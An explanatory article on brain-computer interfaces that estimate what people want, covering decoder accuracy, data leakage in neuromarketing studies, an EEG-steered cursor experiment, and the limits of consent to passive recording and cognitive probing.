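# Brain-computer interfaces that infer what people want: accuracy, consent and decisions made in the user's place

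## What a brain or body signal can say about what someone wants

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into an output, such as a cursor movement, a word on a screen or a change in a piece of software. Jacques Vidal described one of the first in 1973, according to *An open-source human-in-the-loop BCI research framework* (Gemborn Nilsson, Tufvesson and colleagues, 2023). Much of the research since then has aimed to help people with paralysis spell words, steer a wheelchair or move a prosthetic limb, all uses in which the machine carries out a decision the person has made.

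Some BCIs estimate what a person likes, intends or would choose, and then act on the estimate. They use brain activity, sometimes together with eye movements, pupil size, heart rate or skin conductance. The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on what "preference" means, because a signal that tracks one meaning of the word may be a poor guide to another.

### Five things called preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "preference" in everyday English can mean comparing the value of two things, favouring one of them or ranking them for a choice. Systems that act on brain signals require somewhat finer distinctions.

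A woman on a diet sits down at a café table with a slice of chocolate cake on it. If she took a bite, she would enjoy it, which would be a momentary liking. The sight of the cake also tempts her, more so because she skipped lunch. This is a craving, and it can be strong even if the cake turns out to be dry. She reaches for the water jug behind the cake, so the goal of her current action is water. When the waiter offers cake or fruit, she says "cake", which is a choice between options. The next morning a friend asks how she wants to eat this month, and she answers "without cake" and gives her reasons. This is a considered judgement, in which she weighs everything she thinks relevant. It conflicts with her order, but she was sincere both times.

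Laboratory work supports the split between liking and craving. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain areas under study. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when given a sweet solution by mouth. In a human experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users reported that both were placebo and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and rival accounts of addiction put more weight on escape from withdrawal, but the users' reports differed from their button presses whichever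 theory is right.

The timing of a recording also matters. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes craving of this kind as a temporary peak, often set off by a cue, whereas goal-directed wanting depends on memory and on expectations about what an action will bring. A recording made just as the cake arrives would measure the craving at its peak.

People's choices can also differ from their considered judgements. For *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of 80 people in the Netherlands who were dieting to lose or maintain weight. During the scan, participants rated 50 foods for taste and healthiness and decided which they would eat. The two ratings were nearly uncorrelated. In some trials, participants needed self-control to turn down a tasty unhealthy food or accept a healthy one they disliked. Only 15 of the 80 did so in at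 least half of these trials. A system trained on the choices of the other 65 would learn to serve them food that their diets rule out.

The scans do not resolve this. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, increased with how firmly participants said yes to a food. It tracked health ratings among the 15 and taste among the 65, but when Scholz and colleagues compared the two groups directly on health, the difference was not statistically significant. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* found that the regions that tracked a food's overall value overlapped with those that tracked its taste and its healthiness. Stronger activity there is therefore compatible with a decision to eat a tasty food, a healthy one or any other.

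### Kinds of interface and ways of recording

Researchers commonly sort BCIs by what the user does. In an active BCI, the user deliberately produces a mental state for the system to detect, for instance by imagining moving the left hand. A reactive BCI presents stimuli and detects which one the user is attending to. For example, the well-known P300 speller flashes letters one after another. The user waits for the letter she wants, and her brain responds differently when it appears. A passive BCI reads brain activity that the user is not deliberately producing to control anything, such as signs of tiredness or mental workload.

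Someone who imagines a movement or waits for a letter is making a stated choice, meaning that she deliberately expresses a decision through a channel she controls, although the system may still misread it. A passive BCI produces an inferred preference, the system's estimate of what she wants, whether or not she has expressed it. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* makes a similar distinction, in which only active and reactive BCIs let users change something intentionally. Users of a passive BCI may not know that they are changing anything. Grissmann, Zander and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control*, mention an experiment in which participants' brain responses improved the path of a cursor although nobody had told them they were supplying information.

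The recording methods differ in what they measure:

- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It follows fast changes well and is cheap and portable, but it locates their source poorly.
- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method in the diet study, measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect trace of nerve activity.
- Near-infrared recording uses light to measure changes in the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.
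- Implanted electrodes pick up electrical activity on the surface of the brain or inside it.

Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) explain in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* that implants give a cleaner signal than scalp electrodes but require surgery and can scar the tissue around the device. All of these methods record voltages or changes in the blood, and inferring what someone wants from those recordings requires a statistical model, called the decoder.

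### From recording to action

In a flight-simulator study, *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) tried to tell from EEG whether a pilot's brain had processed a cockpit alert as relevant. They recorded 24 aircrew using 32 electrodes. They filtered out very slow and very fast fluctuations to clean the signal, then cut it into short stretches, each tied to the moment of a sound.

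To provide labelled examples, each participant listened to ten blocks of 60 tones before flying and counted the rare tones of one particular pitch. Because the computer had played the tones, every stretch of EEG could be labelled "target", which mattered to the task, or "standard", which did not. In the training step, a program used these examples to work out, separately for each person, the weighted combination of voltages that best distinguished the two. The trained decoder then scored how closely new stretches of EEG from the simulated flight resembled the response to a target. Klaproth and colleagues fed the result into a computer model of the pilot, which matched the pilots' actual responses to alerts and radio messages 87 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a model without EEG.

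To act on preferences, a system must also turn the score into a probability, say 70 per cent that the user wants the left-hand item, and compare it with a threshold above which it acts. The designer chooses the threshold, which should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A music player can use a lower threshold than software that sends messages in someone's name. Below the threshold, the system can ask the user or do nothing. Withholding action because the estimate is too uncertain is called abstention.

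Of these steps, labelling has the most influence on what the decoder's output means. In the tone task, the label came from the experimenter's knowledge of the situation. Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015), in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state*, list this as one source of labels, alongside behaviour, self-report and expert judgement. With preferences, the right answer isn't known in advance, so the label nearly always comes from something a person said or did. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* describes the usual ways of measuring wanting, which are to ask people to rate how much they want to eat an item right now or to see how hard they will work for it.

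A decoder learns to predict the labels it is trained on. A decoder trained on the cocaine users' reports would have predicted no preference between the buttons, while one trained on their button presses would have predicted a preference for cocaine. More brain data would not show which of the two to call their real preference. Brouwer and colleagues warn against assuming that the physiological measure is right whenever it disagrees with what a person reports. The application may be wrong, or the person's introspection may be unreliable, and it is hard to tell which.

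### What an accuracy figure means

Klaproth and colleagues put the typical accuracy of such decoders at 65 to 95 per cent for a single event. This figure means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach, which is 50 per cent when there are two equally common answers. In the tone task, standards outnumbered targets by roughly five to one or more, so a program that labelled every tone "standard" would be right on more than 80 per cent of those two kinds of tone without any brain data. In small samples, a high score can also be luck. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get at least 14 right about once in 17 attempts.

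Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a decoder detects, such as the share of occasions when the person wanted the cake that it correctly identified. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly identifies as non-cases. Reporting both figures shows the flaw in the program that always answers "standard", which has a specificity of 100 per cent but a sensitivity of zero. For a working decoder, lowering the threshold for detecting a case raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

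Because the threshold can be adjusted, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly picked real case scores higher than a randomly picked non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every real case scores higher than every non-case.

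A decoder can rank items well and still give unreliable probabilities. It is well calibrated if, for example, the person wants the item on about 70 per cent of the occasions when the decoder gives a probability of 70 per cent. Halving every probability would leave the decoder's AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration. Calibration matters a great deal for a system that acts when the probability is above 90 per cent and abstains when it is below.

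Published figures can also be too high. Brouwer and colleagues give the example of an experiment that alternates easy and hard work in five-minute blocks. If the researchers train on a random half of the one-second samples and test on the rest, most test samples will resemble a training sample from the same block simply because the two were recorded seconds apart. Trying many settings and reporting the best also inflates results. Scholz and colleagues demonstrated a related problem. Following an earlier study, they picked for each dieter the single point in a prefrontal region that best separated successful from failed self-control, and found the expected difference. They then did the same in white matter, the brain's wiring, and found a difference there too, though none should exist. When they averaged over the whole prefrontal region, the difference there disappeared.

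A decoder can succeed for the wrong reason. EEG electrodes pick up muscle activity, so Brouwer and colleagues point out that a supposed detector of mental workload may be detecting frowns. A decoder that passed a sound test can also fail later. Grissmann and colleagues note that many decoders learn from a single calibration session and cannot follow changes in the signal caused by a new setting or a change of mood. Frustration with an interface that works poorly may be one such change.

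### Priors and Bayes' rule

Sensitivity and specificity do not yet give the probability that this person wants this thing now. That also depends on how likely it was before the recording. A model's expectation before it sees the present signal is its prior, and it may come from the person's own past or from other people's behaviour. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two: start from how likely the claim was, then adjust for how much more often the new evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. In odds form:

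posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a decoder that detects whether a diner wants dessert has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent. It gives a positive reading for 80 per cent of diners who want dessert and 20 per cent of those who don't, so a positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A negative reading has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. If one diner in ten wants dessert, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive reading raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31 per cent.

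| Prior probability | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

With the low prior, more than two thirds of the positive readings are false alarms. With the high prior, the risk is that past choices outweigh a correct signal. If a diner has ordered dessert nine times out of ten, the system will still put the probability that she wants it at 69 per cent after a signal that she does not. That estimate is sound as long as tonight resembles the other nights, but if she started a diet this morning, the prior is out of date. The rule also works only if there is a fact about what she wants, and there may not be one if she has not made up her mind.

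### What counts as agreeing

Even when a system correctly infers what someone wants, that person may never have agreed to the inference. Michael Do writes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a student project in neuroethics, that valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by a competent person. Consent is informed if people know what the system records, what it infers and what it will do as a result. It is voluntary if they can refuse or withdraw without coercion, which is doubtful when an employer hands out the headsets. People are competent if they can understand the decision, weigh it and communicate it, though a paralysed patient may understand it and lack only the means to show it.

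Passive BCIs make it hardest to keep users informed. Do argues that people will know less about inferences from mental processes they are hardly aware of, and may be less likely to intend to convey them. In Do's view, an active BCI leaves more room for autonomy because it depends on voluntary input. Agreeing to one step also does not mean agreeing to the next. The woman in the café might let a headset record her EEG and be curious to see an estimate of her cravings without agreeing to let the software order for her.

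## Predicting purchases from brain and body signals

To predict what shoppers will buy, companies usually rely on questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. The answers can mislead, because people forget what they felt, say what sounds respectable or follow the loudest person in the group. Neuromarketing adds recordings of the brain and body. Firms had been selling these services for more than 15 years when Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues published *Machines learn neuromarketing* (2021). They complained that many of the firms release neither the data nor the methods needed to check their predictions. Hakim's team published its own data and code, along with an experiment that measured how much EEG adds to a questionnaire.

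### Six food commercials

Thirty-three adults in Israel watched half an hour of comedy sketches interrupted by commercials, as on television. The commercials advertised six foods costing about $1.60 to $3, and each commercial ran three times. Eight electrodes, most of them at the front of the head, recorded EEG. The participants then spent 15 minutes answering questions about the commercials and products, including how much they liked each product and whether they meant to buy it. Finally, they made 90 choices between two products, seeing every possible pair six times. They took home the product they had picked in one randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to pick what they wanted. Two recordings went missing, leaving 31 people.

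Hakim and colleagues ranked the six products for each person based on that person's choices. They reduced the EEG from each viewing to 15 numbers. Five measured the strength of the signal at the forehead in five frequency bands, and five measured the difference between the left and right sides of the head in the same bands. The other five measured how closely the person's signal rose and fell with the average of everyone else's, which researchers use to gauge engagement. Three further numbers summarised the questionnaire.

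The best accuracy, 68.5 per cent, came from combining EEG with the questionnaire on an easy version of the task. The decoder received data from a person watching the commercial for either her favourite or her least favourite of the six products, and had to identify which. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The questionnaire alone scored 64.4 per cent and EEG alone 66.3 per cent, so adding EEG to the questionnaire gave about four more correct answers in every hundred. The decoder failed to separate the third-ranked product from the fourth. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that firms usually need this harder kind of comparison, for instance between two versions of one commercial.

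They also predicted all six ranks and reported that adding EEG to the questionnaire cut the root mean square error by 20 per cent, from 2.39 to 1.91. This error is roughly the number of places by which a prediction misses, with large misses weighted more heavily. Models trained on shuffled labels scored about 2.4. However, a program that ignored the data and gave every product rank 3 would score about 1.78, because it could never miss by more than three places. An error of 1.91 is better than random guessing, but it doesn't show that the models could put six products in order. Part of the improvement may have come from predictions that moved towards the middle ranks. The comparison between favourite and least favourite is sounder evidence.

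The signal was also unstable. A person's EEG values for the same commercial correlated only weakly from one viewing to another, with coefficients of 0.27 at most. The ranking of the six commercials by EEG value within each round was more consistent, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.62. A reading for one product therefore meant little unless compared with the same person's readings for the other five, which software that records someone looking at a single item could not do.

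### Activity recorded before any choice

The participants watched the commercials before anyone asked them to choose anything. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues tested this approach with fMRI in *Choice from non-choice* (2011), where they predicted consumer preferences from brain activity recorded during passive viewing. If the brain responds to an object's value even when the person has no decision to make, a recording can carry information about a choice before the person knows they will face it. Hakim and colleagues cite the study as also finding, like their own, that brain responses to two items differ more the further apart the items are in someone's preferences. That would explain why the decoder could separate favourites from least favourites but not the middle ranks.

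*Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) also used fMRI, and predicted which of two food packages people chose with up to 61.2 per cent accuracy. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* describes an influential fMRI experiment by Knutson and colleagues, in which activity in three brain regions predicted purchases better than people's own ratings alone. One of these regions, the nucleus accumbens, is involved in anticipating gains, and another, the insula, in anticipating losses. fMRI scanners are expensive and not portable, so much of the field uses EEG.

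### What EEG adds to asking

Hakim and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had checked whether EEG improved on self-report. Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) found that EEG did not improve predictions of how strongly sales respond to advertising. Christoforou and colleagues (2017) found that it did improve predictions of films' box-office takings, but they fitted their model to all their data, leaving none to test it on.

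A better questionnaire might have closed the four-point gap. Hakim and colleagues kept all 15 EEG measures but compressed the questionnaire into three numbers because this generally improved its predictions. They concede that refining the questionnaire further could help, although they think a perfect one is out of reach. Their results show that EEG carried some information that the questionnaire missed. They argue that EEG adds information about unconscious processes, but the difference could also be because the questionnaire contained the wrong questions, or because people changed their minds between filling it in and choosing.

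Hakim and colleagues estimate that an EEG experiment with 30 people costs about $5,600, not counting the headset, compared with about $200 for an online questionnaire with 100 respondents. They consider the difference small beside an advertising budget of $1 million. The expense would be harder to justify for someone who wants help choosing a snack, since participants in the experiment took at most three seconds over each choice and made all 90 in less than seven minutes.

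### One person or a whole market

Hakim's team also tried to predict how popular the commercials were with the public. It measured popularity by the answers of 172 people who watched the commercials online and, separately, by YouTube views, likes, dislikes and comments. Adding EEG to the laboratory questionnaire reduced the error by almost 13 per cent for both measures. The lowest error was 1.78, for the YouTube ranking, which is the same as the error of the program that always outputs "3".

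Predicting popularity is easier than predicting one person's taste, because each commercial has the same popularity rank for everyone. The decoder had been trained on other participants' responses to every commercial in the test, so it could have learned to recognise a commercial from the brain's response to its length or brightness and then given its known rank. Hakim and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but point out that individual tastes varied and that five of the six products had similar average ranks. The sixth, a candy, was clearly more popular, so recognising its commercial could also have helped the decoder predict individual preferences.

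EEG alone predicted participants' own rankings better than the questionnaire alone, but the questionnaire was better at predicting the public's ranking. For a firm, predicting the public's ranking is often enough. If 60 per cent of customers prefer product A, a shop that can stock only one product does well to stock A. But a service that infers what each customer wants will disappoint 40 per cent of them if it sends everyone A.

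The participants had given written consent to the experiment, and no decoder chose for them. They had clicked on the product they took home. The models produced a prediction every time, however weak the signal. A service that placed orders would need to abstain when two products were nearly tied.

### Gaze, heartbeat and facial expression

Neuromarketing studies often add body measurements, which are cheaper and simpler to analyse than EEG. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) separates measures of attention from measures of arousal, meaning how stirred up a person is.

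- Eye trackers record where someone looks and for how long, which shows what has drawn her attention. She may linger on a cereal box because she likes it or because she cannot find the sugar content.
- Pupils widen with excitement and mental effort. They also widen in dim light, so a dark picture on a screen can have the same effect as an exciting one.
- Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active, are measures of arousal.
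- Facial expressions can point to a particular emotion, such as disgust or anger. They are less help with a shopper who smiles out of politeness or keeps a straight face.

Arousal does not show whether someone likes or dislikes a thing. A shopper's heart may beat faster because a coat is beautiful or because its price is outrageous. If her heart speeds up equally often for coats she loves and coats she hates, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the reading does not change the odds of a purchase. Heart rate may still indicate how strong a reaction is once another signal has shown whether it is positive or negative.

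EEG might supply the direction. Across 174 papers, Byrne and colleagues found that two measures tracked preference most consistently. One was the difference in alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, between the left and right front of the head. The other was the late positive potential, a voltage change linked to the conscious evaluation of emotional material. Even these gave mixed results. Hakim and colleagues found no significant relation between the alpha difference and people's choices. They did find one for differences in two faster frequency bands, but knew of no earlier work that explained why.

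### How accuracies above 95 per cent can arise

Some papers report far higher accuracy. *Multimodal consumer choice prediction using EEG signals and eye tracking* (Usman, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) lists three results between 96 and 97 per cent, including 96.89 per cent from *An Ensemble Model for Consumer Emotion Prediction Using EEG Signals for Neuromarketing* (Shah, Usman and colleagues, 2022). *EEG-Based Consumer Behavior Prediction* (Afshar and Azimi, 2025) lists two results of about 97 per cent, each from 25 people who viewed 42 product images. The largest study it lists, with 213 people, reached about 85 per cent. *Predicting Consumer Behavior* (Kapoor Saraya, 2025) reviews a claim of 95 per cent by Amin and colleagues, who reanalysed recordings of 25 people. The team that made those recordings had reached 70 per cent.

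A high accuracy figure from a small sample may still be sound. These lists include accuracies but not how each team divided its data into training and test sets, so readers cannot tell from them which results are sound. A figure can come out too high in three common ways.

One problem is that pieces of the same recording can end up in both the training and test sets, as in the alternating blocks that Brouwer and colleagues warned about. Cutting the recording into overlapping windows makes this worse. Suppose each one-second window shares half its data with the next, and a program shuffles the windows into ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth. About 99 per cent of the test windows will then overlap with at least one training window, usually with the same label. The decoder can score well by matching these neighbours, even if it has learned nothing about preference. This is a form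 of data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. Hakim and colleagues avoided it by moving all three of a person's viewings of a commercial into the test set together.

Testing a decoder on people whose recordings were also used to train it can also inflate the result. EEG differs widely between people, so a decoder can learn to identify them. If Anna likes 80 per cent of the pictures she sees and Ben likes 20 per cent, a decoder that identifies whose recording it has can predict "like" every time for Anna and "dislike" every time for Ben. It will be right 80 per cent of the time without any information about the pictures. Hakim and colleagues tested on people whose other data was in the training set, so their 68.5 per cent result does not show how well the decoder would work on someone new. Kapoor Saraya's review reports that Amin and colleagues divided their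 data into training and test sets, but not whether the same people appeared in both.

The third way is to try many models and report the best. If 20 useless models each guess the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will get 31 or more right (62 per cent). Kapoor Saraya reproduces 30 accuracies from Amin and colleagues, for six methods and five brain areas, ranging from 52 to 95 per cent. A decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no splits, scored highest. A random forest, which pools the votes of many such trees, never got above 60 per cent, which is odd because pooling usually helps. Kapoor Saraya warns that the winning model may have been overfitted, meaning that it had learned patterns peculiar to this dataset. Hakim and colleagues also reported the best of several models, but they chose from only four for the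 main comparison. They averaged each model's results over 10,000 random splits of the data and compared them with those of the same model trained on shuffled labels, which makes a lucky result much less likely.

### Two analyses of one supermarket brochure

For their own study, Usman and colleagues used NeuMa, a public dataset of 42 Greek speakers. The participants browsed a digital supermarket brochure with 144 products on six pages and clicked on the ones they wanted, 18 on average. Twenty-one dry sensors recorded EEG, while an eye tracker followed gaze and pupil size. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping one-second windows and described each window with standard statistics, such as the average and the variance, and with features learned by neural networks. They then combined classifiers to predict whether the person had bought the product.

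EEG alone reached 74 per cent accuracy, eye tracking alone 65 per cent and the two together 84 per cent. Part of the gain over EEG alone came from the classifiers, which the researchers also changed. With a simpler combination of classifiers, the two together reached 80 per cent.

Information from the test data may have leaked into training. Usman and colleagues shuffled their examples into ten groups and do not say whether they kept windows from the same person or the same viewing together. They also balanced the numbers of purchases and non-purchases by blending similar real examples into artificial ones. If they did this before dividing the data, as the order of their description suggests, some of the artificial examples used for training may have been made from test examples. The paper does not show whether either problem raised the score.

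Testing a decoder on equal numbers of purchases and non-purchases also raises the share of its predicted purchases that are real. The published scores are consistent with such a test, in which 83 per cent of predicted purchases were real. But the participants bought only one product in eight, and at that rate only about 41 per cent of the same decoder's predicted purchases would be real.

"Prediction" also means less here than in Hakim's experiment, which recorded EEG before people made their choices. The brochure recordings were made while people were looking at a product and deciding whether to click on it. The decoder may therefore have detected the decision, or the hand getting ready to click, rather than how much the person liked the product.

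Afshar and Azimi analysed the EEG from the same dataset without creating artificial purchases. To prevent leakage, they chose and scaled their measures using the training data only. About 79 per cent of their examples were products that the person did not buy, and several of their models did little but answer "no purchase":

| Model | Accuracy | Purchases detected | Predicted purchases that were real |
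|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no purchase" | 79% | 0% | none predicted |
| Random forest | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Gaussian process | 79% | 2% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 51% | 29% |
| Graph neural network (BalancedGAT) | 62% | 54% | 29% |

The last model, which treats the electrodes as a connected network, detected the most purchases. When it predicted a purchase, the probability that one occurred was 29 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent without the prediction. An online shop might use these predictions to rearrange a page of suggestions, but they would be a poor basis for placing an order for the customer.

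### Tests for a claim to predict preferences

A decoder meant for the public has to work on new people. To test this, researchers leave out every recording from one group of participants, train the decoder on the rest, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until everyone has been in the test group. A device with a single owner may be trained on that person's recordings, but it has to keep working on later days, when the owner's mood and the position of the electrodes will have changed. Hakim's participants came for one session of about an hour, so their data cannot show whether the decoder would still have worked the following week.

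It also has to work on new products, so the training data must exclude every participant's recordings for the products in the test. Six products are too few for this, and Hakim and colleagues call for studies with more products and people. The test should include products that a person likes almost equally, since people seldom need help choosing between their favourite and least favourite. A method that works with one kind of material may not work with another. In a comparison that Usman and colleagues quote, a method credited to Hakim's team scored only 52.75 per cent on the supermarket brochure.

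Finally, the decoder should improve on asking people what they want. Researchers should refine the questions as carefully as the EEG analysis and test both on the same people and products. In Hakim's experiment, the participants' own choices defined the right answer, so a decoder could at best match those choices. To show that a brain recording can be a better guide than what someone says she wants, researchers would need to measure a later outcome, such as whether she finished the product and bought it again a month later.

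## Reading approval without asking for it: an EEG-steered cursor and an image generator

In the shopping experiments, the decoders' predictions didn't change which product anyone received. A decoder can also be part of a system that acts, for example by moving a cursor or drawing an image. The system then estimates from the person's EEG whether she approves, repeats what she seems to like and changes what she doesn't, all without her giving a command.

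### Brain responses as a reward

People's EEG changes within a fraction of a second when they perceive an error or an unwanted outcome. Researchers call this brief change an error-related potential. It can follow a mistake by a machine the person is watching, or the person's own slip, such as a typing mistake, which a computer can then undo. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, chose the signal because it is automatic, so the person does not have to stop what she is doing to rate the machine.

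One explanation for such responses is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and compares the prediction with what it perceives. This is how people catch a falling cup, according to TU Berlin's *Brain-Computer Interface* (2017), a press release about the cursor experiment described below. If the theory is right, the EEG shows whether an event matched what the person expected, which is often but not always what she wanted. A system that took every surprise for disapproval would wrongly record disapproval from a football fan who expected her team to lose and was delighted when it won.

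To learn from these responses, a system can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Kim and colleagues take it from the decoder instead:

reward = 1 − probability of an error-related potential

Suppose a robot arm passes close to a glass of water and the decoder gives an 80 per cent probability that the person watching had an error response. The reward is 0.2. If the arm then takes a wider path and the probability falls to 10 per cent, the reward is 0.9. After enough attempts, the program will favour the wider path.

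The decoder can misread many single responses and still be useful, because the program combines its readings. If each reading is right 75 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five readings about the same action will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help if the decoder keeps making the same mistake, for instance when a bright flash on the screen always produces a response that looks like an error.

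### Steering a cursor without knowing it

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of such a loop on 19 people with an average age of 25. Each participant wore 64 electrodes and watched a red cursor jump between the points of a four-by-four grid. One corner was marked as the target, and the cursor started near the opposite corner. It could move to any neighbouring point, including diagonally, so it had up to eight possible directions.

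The cursor's first 600 moves were random, while the researchers collected examples to train a personal decoder. They used only the clearest cases, with moves straight towards the target as one class and moves at least 135 degrees off course as the other. The decoder learned to distinguish the two classes using the average voltage at each electrode in eight short time windows, which together ran from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each move.

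Sixteen of the participants went on to the second stage, in which the decoder classified their response to each move in real time. If it classified a move as correct, the program made the cursor more likely to go in that direction again, and if incorrect, less likely. The program never received the target's location. Over a series of moves, its probabilities for the eight directions became a simple model of where the person wanted the cursor to go.

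A cursor that moves at random will eventually hit the target, so Zander and colleagues counted the moves the cursor took to reach it. They also simulated a cursor that received correct feedback on every move, which shows the best possible result with this learning method. The table gives the median number of moves.

| Grid | Random moves | With the EEG decoder | With perfect feedback (simulated) |
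|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The decoder closed 82 per cent of the gap between random and perfect performance on the small grid and 88 per cent on the large one. The second result is more impressive because the decoder had no training data from the large grid.

The medians leave out the slow searches. Each of the 16 participants watched 120 moves on each grid, or 1,920 moves per grid. The cursor hit the target 88 times on the small grid, about once every 22 moves, and 47 times on the large one, about once every 41 moves. These averages include attempts that ended without a hit. Seven participants each had one attempt on the small grid that ran out of moves.

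The main text gives no percentage for how often the decoder classified a single move correctly. The number of moves is an indirect measure of its accuracy, since it also depends on the grid's size and how strongly the program reacts to each reading.

### What the participants knew and what the signal contained

Zander and colleagues write that they told participants about the nature of the experiment and the recording, and that everyone signed a consent form. They also write that participants were not aware of influencing the cursor, and TU Berlin reports that participants did not know they could. If they had known, they might have tried to steer it on purpose, and the experiment could not have shown that people can control a cursor without intending to.

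Participants had to judge every move as "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and press one of two keys, although TU Berlin says they simply watched the screen. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to steer. The participants did not know what effect their judgements had, but they were making them deliberately. The experiment therefore does not show whether the decoder would have worked as well on someone who was watching idly or had no opinion about the moves.

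Participants pressed a key after every cursor move, and a program could have steered the cursor with those key presses alone. Zander and colleagues acknowledge that people could have supplied the information deliberately, but argue that reading it from the brain spares them the effort of turning a judgement into a command. Participants in this experiment still made that effort when they pressed the keys.

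The participants did not choose the target either. The researchers marked a corner and asked them to judge progress towards it, so the decoder's output can be checked against a known right answer, but the "preference" came from the instructions. Someone choosing a holiday has no preset target, and where she wants to go may change as she looks at the options.

There is also a dispute about whether the EEG reflected valence, meaning how good or bad the move seemed to the person, or visual salience, meaning how much the move stood out. The two could easily go together here. For example, a jump towards the target may land closer to where the participant is already looking. Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019), in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, designed a new version of the task to separate the two. In data from their first eight participants, both played a part. The title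 of a conference paper by Krol, Pawlitzki, Gramann and Zander, listed in *NAT22 Neuroadaptive Technology Conference 2022* (2022), adds serial dependency, meaning that the response to one event depends partly on the events before it.

The mixture hardly matters for moving a cursor, as long as it points towards the target, but it would matter for a system that chose news stories or products. A shocking photograph stands out whether or not anyone wants to see more like it, and a decoder that partly measured salience could count the shock as approval.

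The original recordings suggest that the brain's response carried more detail than the yes or no that the program used. About 180 milliseconds after a jump, the voltage at an electrode near the front of the head varied steadily with how far the move was off course, except that moves 124 degrees off course and moves in the opposite direction produced much the same response. The decoder's output also varied with the angle, although it was trained only on examples from the two extremes. A later system might use this to distinguish a slightly wrong move from a very wrong one.

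### Being recorded and being probed

Each jump moved the cursor across the grid and provoked a response that the program could learn from. Krol, Haselager and Zander call this method cognitive probing in their tutorial *Cognitive and affective probing* (2020). A computer presents something, records the brain's automatic response, and uses the responses so far to decide what to present next. It can collect increasingly specific information this way without the person volunteering any. An email program could use the method to find out which notifications raise someone's mental workload, and then hold those back when she is busy.

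Probing reveals more than passive recording because a brain response is much easier to interpret when its cause is known. An EEG recorded while someone looks out of a window reveals little about which desserts she likes. Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, notes in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that EEG picks up small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a stimulus. These changes could show how a person's attention and decision-making relate to that stimulus, so whoever chooses the stimuli also determines what the recording can reveal.

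Suppose the woman in the café has agreed to let a headset record her EEG while she reads the menu on a tablet. The menu app shows her cake, then fruit, then ice cream, choosing each picture to narrow down which dessert tempts her most. It then shows that dessert at several prices to estimate how much she would pay. She has consented to the recording, but the app looks like an ordinary menu to her, and she does not know that it is selecting pages to test her reactions or that it is now estimating her budget.

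Her consent to the recording does not cover probing. To give informed consent to probing, she must know what the system infers and does, and that it selects what she sees to find something out. Zander and colleagues similarly warn that a system like theirs, which initiates every exchange, can have an agenda, and that its reliance on automatic responses could endanger informed consent. They say users should always have full information about its goals and actions.

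By that standard, the cursor experiment withheld an important fact from participants, which was that their responses were controlling what happened on the screen. The harm was slight, because the program learned only which corner the researchers had already marked. The same procedure would be harder to defend if the grid were a set of political messages or loan offers. Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that changes its plot to suit the reader's emotional responses. They add that the reader would not need to know the system existed, but a reader who didn't know could not have consented to it.

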